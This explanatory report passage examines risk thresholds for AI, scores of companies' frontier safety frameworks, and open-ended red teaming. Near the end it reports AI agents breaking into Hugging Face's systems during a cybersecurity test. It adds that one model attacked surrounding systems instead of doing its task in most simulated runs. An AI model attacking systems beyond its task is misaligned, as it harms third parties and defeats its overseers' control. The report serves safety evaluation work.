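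Deciding when safeguards are good enough is harder without an estimate of harm. Murray and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which gives engineers a limit to compare a design with. Touzet and colleagues suggest a similar system for AI, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with a limit set in advance. They also found that all five industries they examined combine such probabilities with fixed requirements, so thresholds and loss estimates can be used together.

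### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies, including OpenAI's, against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

Companies scored poorly on connecting tests to risk. Stelling and colleagues want companies to derive their thresholds from risk models that show why the planned safeguards keep the remaining risk within a stated limit. No company reached 25% on defining such a limit, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The median score for risk identification, the part of the review that covers open-ended red teaming and risk modelling, was 16%.

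Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. The companies' frameworks concentrate on categories chosen beforehand, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Finding unidentified risks is the main purpose of open-ended red teaming. It is also where red teaming could contribute most to a risk model, because an unexpected finding can add a new scenario, while a benchmark can only change the numbers in an existing one.

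These scores need some caution because scoring involved judgement, and the reviewers work or have worked at SaferAI, which advocates the kind of risk modelling they reward. They also assessed what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do, so a company with an excellent red team could score poorly if its policy is vague.

A review of documents might miss practices such as OpenAI's response to an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that test to build a new one, which checks whether a model attacks the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

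OpenAI thus turned an unexpected failure into a repeatable measurement. To estimate harm from it, somebody would still have to find out how often agents work under such conditions, how many attempts would get past the safeguards and what each would cost the victim. SaferAI's nine scenarios can't supply those figures, because they all begin with a human attacker.
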